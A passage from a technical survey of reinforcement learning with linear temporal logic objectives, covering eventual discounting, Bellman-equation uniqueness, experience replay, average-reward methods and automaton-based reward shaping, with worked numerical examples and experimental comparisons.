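$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} = 0.$$

Under this condition, the value of every state approaches its satisfaction probability, and when $\gamma$ is above some threshold, the optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. As with $\zeta$, the threshold depends on the unknown environment.

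The tests used two grids where the robot slips sideways 20% of the time. In one, the robot has to reach either of two kinds of safe cell and stay there without touching an unsafe cell. The shortest route from one corner touches an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a different route that almost surely avoids unsafe cells, and it jumped to the part of the automaton that matched the kind of safe cell it had reached.

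The other task takes place in a nursery. The robot has to go back and forth between its charger and a baby, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if it wakes the baby by bumping into a wall. The automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. Under the learned policy, the robot goes to the charger if the baby is still asleep and to the adult if the baby is awake. It couldn't distinguish these cases from its position alone.

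### Fast and risky, or slow and safe

A single discount factor would be simpler, but it can lead the agent to take the wrong risks. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions. After action $A$, the agent visits an accepting state every second step forever. After action $B$, it visits one at every step with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise it ends up in a sink, a state that it can never leave and that earns nothing. With a reward of 1 per visit, the values under ordinary discounting are

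$$V(A) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad V(B) = \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

$B$ looks better whenever $\alpha > 1/(1+\gamma)$. Voloshin and colleagues state that any $\alpha$ above 1/2 is enough, whatever $\gamma$ is, which is too strong: with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha$ has to exceed 2/3. But their conclusion holds, because for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 there are values of $\alpha$ below 1 at which the agent takes the risk. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 lowers the threshold towards 1/2, so the agent takes the risk for more values of $\alpha$.

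Their remedy, eventual discounting, is to discount only at accepting states:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \Gamma_i\,\mathbf{1}[u_i \text{ is accepting}]\Big], \qquad \Gamma_i = \gamma^{\,\text{number of accepting visits before step } i}.$$

This is the 2020 rule of Hahn and colleagues applied to states instead of transitions. Apart from the scale of the rewards, it also matches the scheme with two discount factors when the factor for ordinary steps is 1. The time between visits no longer matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent now prefers $A$.

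| | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.6 |
| Value with ordinary discounting | 5.26 | 6 |
| Value with eventual discounting | 10 | 6 |

In this example, multiplying the last row by $1-\gamma$ gives the satisfaction probabilities exactly. In general there is an error, because a policy also earns rewards for accepting visits on trajectories that fail later. Let $O_\pi$ be the average number of such visits on the failed trajectories of policy $\pi$. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy $\pi_\gamma^*$ that is best under eventual discounting loses at most

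$$\sup_\pi P(\pi \models \varphi) - P(\pi_\gamma^* \models \varphi) \;\le\; 2\log\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi$$

in satisfaction probability. If failed trajectories contain at most five accepting visits on average, $\gamma = 0.99$ limits the loss to about 10 percentage points, and $\gamma = 0.999$ to about one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound exceeds 1 once there are about 50 such visits, and then it gives no information.

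Suppose a patrol route includes a staircase where the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal fall on each round. The robot will eventually fall, so the route's satisfaction probability is 0, but it completes about 10,000 rounds first on average. Another route has a 5% risk of failure at the start and is safe after that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the staircase route has a value of about 99 and the other route 95, so the agent chooses the policy that is certain to fail. The preference reverses only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.998, and the designer can't calculate that threshold without knowing the risk on the stairs.

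With finitely many states and actions, $\sup_\pi O_\pi$ is finite, because it is enough to consider the deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of them. In continuous spaces it can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing for any $\gamma$. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers have finite precision, so the number of policies is finite in practice. The constant is then finite too, but it could still be too large to be useful. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* still describes guarantees for LTL in continuous spaces as an open problem.

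Their other reply is more persuasive. When eventual discounting picks the wrong policy, that policy is hard to distinguish from a successful one for a very long time. Many owners of a patrol robot would be content with 10,000 rounds, even though the task calls for patrolling forever.

### When waiting costs nothing

Eventual discounting has a drawback for credit assignment. Suppose an accepting state is ten steps away and the agent can either move towards it now or wait one step first. The table shows the discount on the next reward in each case.

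| | Move now | Wait one step, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.904 | 0.895 |
| Eventual discounting | 1 | 1 |

Under eventual discounting, waiting has the same value as moving, as long as the agent acts well afterwards. So under the optimal policy, the advantage of a useful step over a pointless but harmless one is zero. An agent with perfectly accurate values could wait at every step and never arrive. Hahn and colleagues encountered this problem in 2018, when their reward had no discounting either. Their software therefore picks at random among all the actions that share the highest value, so that the agent eventually makes progress.

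The values themselves can also be wrong. Q-learning looks for a solution of the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state equal to its reward plus the discounted average value of the next states. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that this equation can have several solutions when ordinary steps have a discount factor of 1. In their example, one action leads to an accepting state that repeats forever, and the other leads to a sink. With the rewards scaled as in the scheme with two discount factors, the equations are

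$$V(\text{accepting}) = 1-\gamma_B + \gamma_B V(\text{accepting}), \qquad V(\text{sink}) = V(\text{sink}).$$

The accepting state must have a value of 1, but any number solves the equation for the sink. If that number is 2, the agent prefers the sink.

Q-learning can't correct such a value, because the bracketed term in its update is always zero there. Bozkurt and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that if all values start at 1, the agent can never lower any of them. Optimistic starting values, which helped agents explore in the office experiments with reward machines, would therefore be harmful here.

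Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is unique if either the discount factor for ordinary steps is below 1 or the value is set to 0 in every region that the agent can't leave and that contains no accepting state. They list several works that allow a factor of 1, including eventual discounting and *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023). The 2023 paper proves for a broader family of rewards that the highest return and the highest satisfaction probability coincide. Such proofs concern the true values and don't ensure that a learner finds them.

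If the values are stored in a table and all start at 0, the sinks stay at 0. With a neural network, training on similar states can raise a sink's value, and nothing lowers it again. The designer can identify a sink of the automaton in advance and fix its value, but can't do the same for a dead end in an unknown building.

### Replaying imagined jumps

None of these reward schemes helps an agent that never completes its first round. Voloshin and colleagues address this sparse reward with LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER), which extends the relabelling of CRM to tasks that never end. A Q-learning agent stores the relabelled steps and every jump it could have made along the way, which is valid because a jump doesn't affect the environment.

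Policy gradients need whole trajectories because the weight of an action depends on the rewards that follow it. LCER therefore keeps the sequence of environment states and actions, restarts the automaton from each of its states, and recomputes the run. It then adds a copy for each moment when the agent could have jumped.

Suppose an agent has to settle in the yellow zone. In a 100-step trajectory, it first enters the zone at step 60 and stays there. In the copies that jump earlier, the automaton goes straight to its sink. The copy that jumps at step 60 receives a reward at each of the remaining steps. A single trajectory thus contains evidence about when to jump, even if the agent never jumped.

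The convergence proof for CRM doesn't cover this version, because the copies are off-policy experience, for which a plain policy gradient isn't valid.

In continuous environments, the agent jumps with a learned probability. Otherwise, it draws an ordinary action from a normal distribution.

Voloshin and colleagues compared learning with and without LCER on five tasks:

- visiting two areas of a 10 × 10 grid while avoiding a third
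- collecting food in a small Pacman maze, where a ghost chases the agent 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random
- settling in the yellow zone of a continuous plane
- alternating between two zones of the same plane while avoiding another
- driving a simulated car around a circular track without crashing

LCER clearly improved results in every environment except the driving one. Perhaps the main difficulty there is steering, and changing the automaton state adds little information about how to steer.

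Both methods compared used eventual discounting, so the experiments are evidence for the replay method but not for the discounting. The final policies look right in the sample trajectories, but Voloshin and colleagues note that measuring the probability that a policy satisfies its specification is an open problem outside finite environments.

### Average reward

An agent can also maximise its average reward per step over an endless run, which removes the discount factor. But a reward of 1 per accepting visit isn't enough. In the example with two actions, $A$ would average 0.5 and $B$ 0.6, so the agent would again choose $B$, the risky action.

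*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) rewards the agent for committing to fixed actions instead of for visits. A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, can work out regions in which the agent can satisfy the formula by following one fixed action per state. A reward machine gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in such a region, and stops for good if the agent departs from the fixed actions. Every step after $A$ now brings a reward, so the averages are 1 and 0.6, the same as the satisfaction probabilities.

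The reward has to depend on past steps as well as the current one. For example, a car might have the task of visiting a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, it drives around elsewhere forever, just like a car that never visits the station. If rewards depended only on the current step, both cars would have the same average reward.

If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine has to record every transition seen so far and revise its regions as the agent discovers more, which makes it exponentially large. An office with 300 pairs of cell and automaton state and four deterministic moves from each pair has 1,200 transitions, so there are up to $2^{1200}$ possible sets of seen transitions.

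The same work gives an algorithm that is certain to find an optimal policy eventually. It solves a series of ordinary discounted problems, where the $k$th has $\gamma = 1 - 1/k$, a permitted error of $1/k$ and a chance of failure of at most $1/k^2$. These chances have a finite sum, so only finitely many attempts fail, and from some point on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. But the agent can't tell when it has reached that point, as one would expect from Yang and colleagues' proof that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a fixed amount of experience.

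In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that learns in a single endless run, without resets. They assume that the agent can get from any environment state to any other. They also restrict the formulas to those that stay true whatever happened earlier, so that $\varphi$ means the same as $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$. The patrol and settling in the yellow zone both qualify, but "never enter $C$" doesn't, because entering $C$ once violates it forever.

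Even under these conditions, the automaton can get stuck. If the agent makes the jump for the yellow zone too early, the automaton enters its sink and the agent can earn no more reward. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. The agent gets 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each reset.

The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. If every policy that keeps resetting does so at least once in 50 steps on average, a penalty of more than 50 is enough. With such a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. The conflict between $A$ and $B$ disappears because the agent can recover from any mistake in this setting. If the formula can be satisfied, the agent can satisfy it with certainty, and any policy with a good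 average reward does so.

Kazemi and colleagues report that their method reliably found optimal policies in endless runs, including cases where earlier methods failed because the automaton got stuck. When they let the earlier methods restart in episodes, those methods took about as long to train as theirs.

They also let the designer add an ordinary reward to maximise among the policies that satisfy the formula. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charger but earn a reward of 1 for each step of work elsewhere. In their version of this task, working for $k$ steps between visits gives an average reward per step of $k/(k+2)$, which is 0.9 for $k = 18$ and 0.99 for $k = 198$. No fixed $k$ is best, since the formula allows ever longer absences as long as the robot always comes back.

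### One policy for many formulas

Recent systems that train one policy for many formulas have gone back to ordinary discounting. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) deliberately give up the guarantee of eventual discounting. They point out that for a simple goal such as $\mathsf{F}\,a$, eventual discounting assigns the same return to a policy that reaches $a$ quickly and one that reaches it much later. In practice, people often prefer the quicker policy even if it succeeds slightly less often.

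DeepLTL searches the automaton for paths that lead to accepting states again and again. It converts each path into a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid, and trains a policy to follow such sequences. Given a new formula, it picks the sequence with the highest estimated value, so if there are several ways to satisfy the formula, it can choose a safer one.

Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, made the same choice for their system, SemLTL. They found that ordinary discounting gives a better training signal in practice. This is probably because it rewards every step that brings the agent closer. With $\gamma = 0.94$, their setting for a small grid, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth 0.54 if the agent moves now and 0.51 if it waits one step first.

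To make success less rare early in training, they first train on simple goals, such as reaching one zone, and introduce longer formulas only when the agent succeeds often enough. They also give a penalty of −1 for reaching a sink of the automaton, so that the agent learns from failures too.

This penalty doesn't remove the bias towards fast and risky policies. In the two-action example, if $\gamma = 0.94$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, $A$ is worth 8.6. $B$ is worth 10 without the penalty and still 9.6 if the agent receives it once when it fails.

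Abate and colleagues tested both systems on a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones. The table gives the average number of accepting visits in test episodes of up to 5,000 steps.

| Endless tasks | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|
| small tasks from earlier work | 14.5 | 18.7 |
| reach several zones in order, then stay in one | 914 | 2,503 |
| repeat a long sequence of visits | 2.1 | 2.4 |
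| keep responding to triggers | no action within 600 seconds | 3.7 |

DeepLTL failed on the last group because it builds the whole automaton and lists its paths before it acts, while SemLTL builds only the states that the robot reaches. The results vary a lot between training runs, so the differences on the first and third groups could be due to chance. Counting visits also favours speed. A robot that completes twenty quick rounds and then enters a forbidden zone scores higher than one that completes ten in the same time and would have continued forever.

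## Reward shaping from the automaton, from 2019

The automaton records an agent's progress through a task, so a designer could reward the agent for each stage instead of only at the end. But extra rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks* (2020), Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues describe an agent from 1998 that had to learn to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers added a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for riding away, so the agent learned to ride in circles.

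### Extra rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of extra reward that no agent can exploit in this way. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which gives every state a score, and adds the discounted change in the score to each reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem states that the new rewards have exactly the same optimal policies as the old ones, whatever the potential. The proof adds up the extra rewards over a trajectory of $T$ steps. Each score appears twice with opposite signs, so almost everything cancels:

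$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the trajectory never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0, provided that $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. If it does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. Either way the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent is already in $s_0$ when it picks its first action, so nothing it does can change this total. For every policy,

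$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

and the best action in each state stays the same. On the bicycle, riding away from the goal would have cost as much as riding back earned, apart from the discount.

The advantages don't change either, because $\Phi(s)$ cancels when we subtract the value of the state. Shaping can therefore help or harm the agent only while its advantage estimates are still wrong.

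The most helpful potential would be the optimal value function. The expected shaped reward for an action would then be $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others, so the agent could judge each action by its immediate reward. Nobody knows the optimal values before learning, but an automaton can supply a rough substitute.

### The office with potentials

Camacho and colleagues proposed such a substitute in 2019. Some of them had already used potentials based on automata in planning, such as the minimum number of transitions to an accepting state. Their new method treats the reward machine itself as a small decision problem in which the agent can produce any label at every step. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, gives the value $v(u)$ of each machine state, and the potential is $\Phi(s,u) = -v(u)$.

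In the office task with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent with coffee is one label away from a reward of 1, so $v(u_1) = 1$. An agent without coffee is one label further away, so $v(u_0) = 0.9$. The potentials are therefore $\Phi(u_0) = -0.9$ and $\Phi(u_1) = -1$, and 0 in both terminal states. The table shows the resulting rewards and those for the opposite sign, $\Phi = +v$.

| Step | Original reward | With $\Phi = -v$ | With $\Phi = +v$ |
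|---|---|---|---|
| bare floor, without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| fetching the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bare floor, with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| breaking a decoration, without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| breaking a decoration, with coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| delivering the coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the negated values, the agent earns 0.9 for stepping on a decoration straight away. This looks like a serious mistake, but an agent that wanders over bare floor forever earns

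$$0.09 + 0.9(0.09) + 0.9^2(0.09) + \dots = \frac{0.09}{1-0.9} = 0.9,$$

which is exactly as much. The two attempts from the small office example also fit the theorem. The failed one earned nothing originally. Its shaped rewards are 0.09, 0.09, 0 and 1, with a discounted total of 0.9. The successful one earns 0.09, 0.09, 0, 0.1 and 2, which comes to 1.556, or 0.9 more than its original return of 0.656. Every attempt gains the same 0.9, so delivering the coffee quickly is still the best policy.

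An untrained agent's value estimates don't yet match these totals. Suppose its table starts at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$. After one try, breaking a decoration has a value of 0.45, a step over bare floor 0.045 and fetching the coffee 0. The reward for the decoration arrives all at once, so its value gets halfway to the correct 0.9 in a single update. An agent that keeps walking into a wall receives its 0.9 spread over many steps, so the value of that move needs 14 updates to get halfway. Until the other values catch up, the table favours breaking decorations.

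Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the designer can't fix this by giving the bad ending a lower potential, because the theorem requires all endings to have the same potential so that $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is the same for all of them. A potential of −1 for a broken decoration would act as a penalty. In the example where a ten-step short cut succeeds nine times in ten and a thirty-step detour always succeeds, this penalty lowers the short cut's return from 0.82 to about 0.73, just below the detour's 0.75. Many designers would welcome that change, but it alters the task instead of only making it easier to learn.

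### The sign and the starting values

Toro Icarte and colleagues chose the negated values, which they say encourage progress, since every step with coffee earns 0.1 and every step without it only 0.09. The positive sign seems better at first because it penalizes decorations and makes fetching the coffee the only step without a penalty until the delivery.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that Q-learning with a potential $\Phi$ behaves exactly as it would without the potential if its starting Q-values were higher by $\Phi(s)$, which helps to explain when each sign works. Toro Icarte and colleagues set their starting Q-values to 2.

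| Shaping | Equivalent starting value in $u_0$ | Equivalent starting value in $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| $\Phi = -v$ | 1.1 | 1 |
| $\Phi = +v$ | 2.9 | 3 |
| highest possible true value | 0.9 | 1 |

Optimistic starting values encourage exploration, but the agent then has to unlearn the excess. The negated potential removes most of that excess and leaves the values just high enough to encourage exploration. The positive potential would add to the excess. But if the table starts at 0, using the negated potential is equivalent to starting at −0.9 and −1. The first action the agent tries then looks better than all the untried ones, and the agent may stop exploring.

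### Better in grids, worse with neural networks

The experiments support this reading. Camacho and colleagues added shaping to QRM, which learns separate values for each machine state, and ran it 30 times in each of three environments. Shaping clearly sped up learning in the office and the Minecraft-like grid. It did not help in the water world, where QRM uses neural networks instead of tables.

Toro Icarte and colleagues repeated the comparison with more methods.

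| Method | Grids | Water world, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the product | better with shaping | worse |
| CRM | better with shaping | worse |
| HRM | worse with shaping | worse |

Camacho and colleagues call the water world result counter-intuitive and don't explain it. The starting values may be the cause, though neither paper tests this. The tables started at 2, but a neural network usually starts with outputs near 0, so the negated potential would make it pessimistic. HalfCheetah adds no evidence, because its rewards depend on joint forces and the method needs a simple reward machine.

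Toro Icarte and colleagues are also unsure why shaping hurts HRM, though it helped slightly under a few settings. One plausible reason is that an option ends as soon as the machine changes state, often in a state whose potential is not 0, so the extra rewards don't cancel. If the option for fetching coffee learns from the shaped rewards plus its bonus of 1, its returns are as follows.

| What the option does | Original return | Shaped return |
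|---|---|---|
| fetches the coffee in three steps | 0.81 | 0.981 |
| wanders forever | 0 | 0.9 |
| breaks a decoration at once | 0 | 0.9 |

Fetching the coffee is still best, but its advantage is now a tenth of what it was, and estimation errors can easily hide a difference that small.

### Advice for tasks that continue

The cancellation above requires a discount factor below 1 or an episode that ends. Jiang and colleagues extended it to agents that maximise average reward over an endless run. They leave out the discount, so the extra rewards over $n$ steps add up to the last potential minus the first. This difference divided by $n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the average reward of the optimal policy stays the same.

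The formulas serve as advice, while an ordinary reward defines the task. For example, a cleaning robot earns a reward for each piece of rubbish it finds, and its owner suggests $\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{kitchen}$, "always stay in the kitchen". An algorithm finds the pairs of state and action from which the robot can, with certainty, avoid ever violating the formula. These pairs get a potential of 1, and all others get a lower potential that depends on the distance to the kitchen.

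Because this potential depends on the action as well as the state, it can change which action has the highest learned value. The robot learns $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, so it has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before comparing actions. Jiang and colleagues also restrict the advice to conditions on the current state, so the potential needs no automaton memory but can't express advice such as "coffee first, then the office".

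For comparison, they used a shield, which steers exploration by blocking every action that could violate the formula and does not change the rewards. The third agent learned without any advice. Each cleaning experiment had 100 runs.

| Where cleaning is needed | Shield | Shaping | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen only | good from the start | soon catches up | much slower |
| kitchen and parts of the corridor | never learns to clean the corridor | best policy | slower at first than shaping |
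| wherever a person walks; advice to keep them in view | best | below the optimum | below the optimum |
| where the person walks and in the corridor; same advice | follows the person and misses rewards | recovers from the advice | slower at first than shaping |

The shield is better when the advice is right, but wrong advice does less harm when it is given through shaping. In the third row, the two unshielded agents kept making random moves throughout the test. These moves could make them lose sight of the person, which lowered their scores even after they had learned a good policy.

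A version of the cart-pole task showed the same pattern. The agent earned a reward only while the pole was upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre. In most trials without advice, it failed to keep the cart in this range. Shaping and shielding both helped greatly. But when the formula narrowed the range to 2 units, the shield blocked useful actions and did worse than shaping.

### Guessing how the automaton moves

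Value iteration on the automaton doesn't measure progress towards the goal when ordinary steps carry no discount, as in eventual discounting. If the agent could choose any label, it would be certain to succeed from every state that isn't a dead end, so all these states would have the same value. The potential would discourage the agent from hitting decorations, but it would be no higher once the agent had coffee.

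Bagatella and colleagues therefore don't assume that the agent controls the automaton. Their method, DRL², treats the automaton as a Markov reward process, a chain of random transitions with rewards and no choices. With $K$ for the matrix of transition probabilities, $R$ for the rewards and $\gamma^{\times}$ for the discount in each state ($\gamma$ in accepting states and 1 elsewhere), the values are

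$$\bar V = (I - \gamma^{\times} \odot K)^{-1} R,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each row of $K$ by the discount for its state. The potential is $+\bar V$, without the minus sign.

At the start of training, the method assumes that all transitions allowed by the automaton are equally likely. In the office, an agent without coffee then has a 1/3 chance each of staying in $u_0$, fetching the coffee and breaking a decoration. An agent with coffee has similar chances. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the automaton stays in the accepting state after the delivery, that state is worth 100. Half of all runs that leave $u_1$ succeed, so $u_1$ is worth 50 and $u_0$ is worth 25.

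| Transition | Extra reward in DRL² | Extra reward with value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| bare floor | 0 | 0 |
| fetching the coffee | 25 | 0 |
| delivering the coffee | 49 | −1 |
| breaking a decoration, without coffee | −25 | −100 |
| breaking a decoration, with coffee | −50 | −100 |

The agent now gets a large reward for its first coffee and a penalty for its first broken decoration, long before its first delivery.

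The method updates the probabilities from experience. It starts each possible transition with imaginary observations, about 333 in this example at the setting for grids, and adds the real ones. If the agent fetches the coffee once and breaks 99 decorations, the estimated chance of leaving $u_0$ safely drops from 0.5 to 334/766, or about 0.44. Without the imaginary observations, every state would have a value of 0 until the agent first reached an accepting state, so the agent would get no extra rewards before then.

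Some automata have no dead end, so every state can reach an accepting one. All the values are then equal again, and the extra rewards vanish. Bagatella and colleagues add an imaginary dead end that the agent might fall into from any state. Because the agent never falls into it, the estimated probability of doing so drops, and the dead end's influence fades.

### When the rewards no longer cancel

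Shaping has weaker guarantees under eventual discounting than in the original theorem. The last potential disappears from the sum only if the discount keeps shrinking, which requires infinitely many visits to accepting states. Bagatella and colleagues state this condition in their proof and admit that it can fail in random environments with a dead end.

Suppose the agent has the coffee and the only way to the office is across a slippery floor, where it succeeds 40% of the time and breaks a decoration otherwise. Trying earns 40 on average, and waiting earns 0. With the potentials above, the extra rewards after a try add up to −50, whether it succeeds or fails. If the agent waits forever, it keeps its potential of 50, and its extra rewards add up to 0.

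| | Try to deliver | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 40 | 0 |
| Total extra reward | −50 | 0 |
| Shaped value | −10 | 0 |

The shaped agent keeps the coffee and never sets off. After many tries, the adaptive probabilities would lower the potential of $u_1$ to about 40, making the two choices equally good. But an agent that stopped trying early would not collect the evidence needed to lower the potential.

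In their grid experiments, Bagatella and colleagues compared DRL² with ordinary Q-learning, with LCER (which relabels experience with other automaton states) and with a bonus for rarely visited automaton states. The tasks were to walk down a corridor without leaving it, to visit a row of zones in order, and to circle through several zones forever. The advantage of DRL² grew as the corridors and zones got longer. In the corridor, DRL² penalised the agent the first time it stepped outside, while the bonus for rare states became a deterrent only after many such visits.

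When the zones were moved closer to the start, so that the agent could reach them with little exploration, LCER did just as well. Potentials from value iteration worked well on some grid tasks and less well on others, as expected from the equal values.

With neural networks, the results were noisier. On a simulated arm, a four-legged robot and HalfCheetah, DRL² was about as good as the best alternatives on the easier tasks and probably better on the harder ones. DRL² didn't show the consistent harm that the negated potentials had caused in the water world.

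### Paying for part of a round

An agent may also have an ordinary reward to earn alongside its formula. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, consider an agent on a continuous plane that must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one, and that also earns a small reward in certain purple regions. The training objective is

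$$\mathcal{R}_\pi + \lambda V_\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ is the return from the purple regions, $V_\pi$ is the eventually discounted return from the formula, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the formula. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the formula take priority in theory. In practice, the agent finds purple regions long before it completes a round, and learns to collect those instead.

The CyclER method lists all the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state without unnecessary loops. Each transition in a route of $n$ transitions gives a reward of $1/n$. The agent can receive this reward only once per transition until it reaches an accepting state, so going back and forth gives no further reward.

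Suppose the agent visits red, then bare floor, then green, and the attempt ends there. The automaton allows three routes.

| Route | Reward for red | Reward for green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three colours at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red, then yellow and green together | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

CyclER bases the reward on the route with the highest total, which here is the last one. The other two routes are impossible because the regions don't overlap, but the designer doesn't have to know that. Without shaping, the reward for this attempt would be 0.

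These rewards are not potential-based, so they don't cancel out. An agent keeps its 2/3 even if it never sees yellow. But an unfinished round is worth less than 1, while endless rounds are worth about 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so partial credit is small compared with the reward for success. Shah and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards is still approximately optimal for the formula.

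However, this makes the learning problem more complicated. The reward for a step depends on which route turns out best later, so the method can't assign it until the round or attempt is over. The policy's input must include the transitions it has already been rewarded for, as well as the automaton state.

Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with LCER on the plane and on two simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. One robot had to keep visiting four coloured zones, and the other had to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. On the robot tasks, CyclER also used robustness to reward movement towards the next transition. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per test run for the best policies found.

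| Method | Plane | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| LCER | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LCER, trained on the formula alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| TLTL robustness | not tested | 0 | 0 |

On the plane, the LCER agent earned 103 from the purple regions and never completed a round, whereas the CyclER agent earned 45. Leaving out the purple reward helped LCER only a little, so distraction by that reward was not its only problem. The weight still matters with CyclER, whose agent completed no rounds at $\lambda = 100$ and two at $\lambda = 300$.

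Completing about two rounds per run shows that the agents can repeat the task, but it gives little evidence about whether they could continue for the hundreds of rounds the formula requires.

### Nothing to follow inside a state

Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlatoLTL* that a potential based only on the automaton is constant while the automaton stays in the same state. An agent without coffee gets the same extra reward for a step towards the coffee as for a step away from it. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, noting that rewards for transitions don't help if random behaviour never causes a transition.

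Cloete and colleagues tested the negated values of Toro Icarte and colleagues on two simulated robot systems. In one, the agent flies two drones that must be at particular points in space, sometimes at the same time. Early in training, the agent learned to crash the drones into the boundary, because ending the attempt gave an immediate reward, as breaking a decoration does in the office. The agent with shaping took about ten million steps to catch up with one without shaping, and ended up only slightly better.

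The crashes happen because the potential is negative. If it were positive, ending an attempt early would penalize the agent. The sign did not affect the main problem in the other system, where a robot arm has to pick up coloured cubes and carry them to set positions and angles. The agent almost never picked up the right cube by chance, so it rarely made a transition that shaping could reward.

### Rough measures of closeness

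PlatoLTL adds potentials that change within an automaton state. For each kind of proposition, the designer supplies a rough measure of closeness $g$, such as minus the distance between the gripper and the cube. The method corrects its sign where necessary, so that it is positive exactly when the proposition is true, and then squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1:

$$\rho = \frac{g}{k + |g|}.$$

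The scale $k$ follows the agent's typical distance from success during training. It starts out large, which gives guidance from far away, and usually shrinks as the agent improves. The potential combines the score $\rho^{+}$ of the condition to reach next with the score $\rho^{-}$ of the condition to avoid:

$$\Phi = w^{+}\rho^{+} - w^{-}\rho^{-},$$

with positive weights $w^{+}$ and $w^{-}$.

Suppose an agent in the continuous office is 2.0 away from the coffee and moves 0.3 per step, with $k = 1$, $w^{+} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and no decorations nearby.

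| Move | Extra reward, automaton only | Extra reward, PlatoLTL |
|---|---|---|
| towards the coffee | 0.0099 | 0.043 |
| none | 0.0099 | 0.007 |
| away from the coffee | 0.0099 | −0.023 |

Reward shaping gives the feedback on every move that Cloete and colleagues wanted. It resembles the robustness rewards from earlier work on TLTL and STL, but the shaping rewards cancel out over the whole attempt. Larger margins can't make up for more failures, and hovering near the coffee without reaching it earns no lasting reward.

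For the same reason, the measure can be crude. A wrong distance may slow the agent down, but it can't change which policy is best. When no sensible measure exists, the designer can score a proposition 1 when it is true and −1 when it is false, and the agent then explores that part of the task without guidance.

### First the cube, then the target

Conditions that must be true at the same time need extra care. To hold a cube at a target position, for example, the robot must first grasp the cube and then carry it there. Robustness scores "and" by taking the lower of the two conditions' scores, which draws an empty gripper to the point halfway between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore let the designer mark a proposition as persistent if it tends to stay true while the robot works on the rest. The potential then depends only on the persistent part until the robot has achieved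 it.

Suppose the cube and the target are 2.0 apart, $k = 1$, and the method reserves scores from −1 to −0.5 for grasping and from −0.5 to 0 for carrying.

| Gripper | Lower of the two scores | With "holding the cube" marked as persistent |
|---|---|---|
| halfway, empty | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| at the cube, about to grasp | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| at the cube, holding it | −0.67 | −0.33 |
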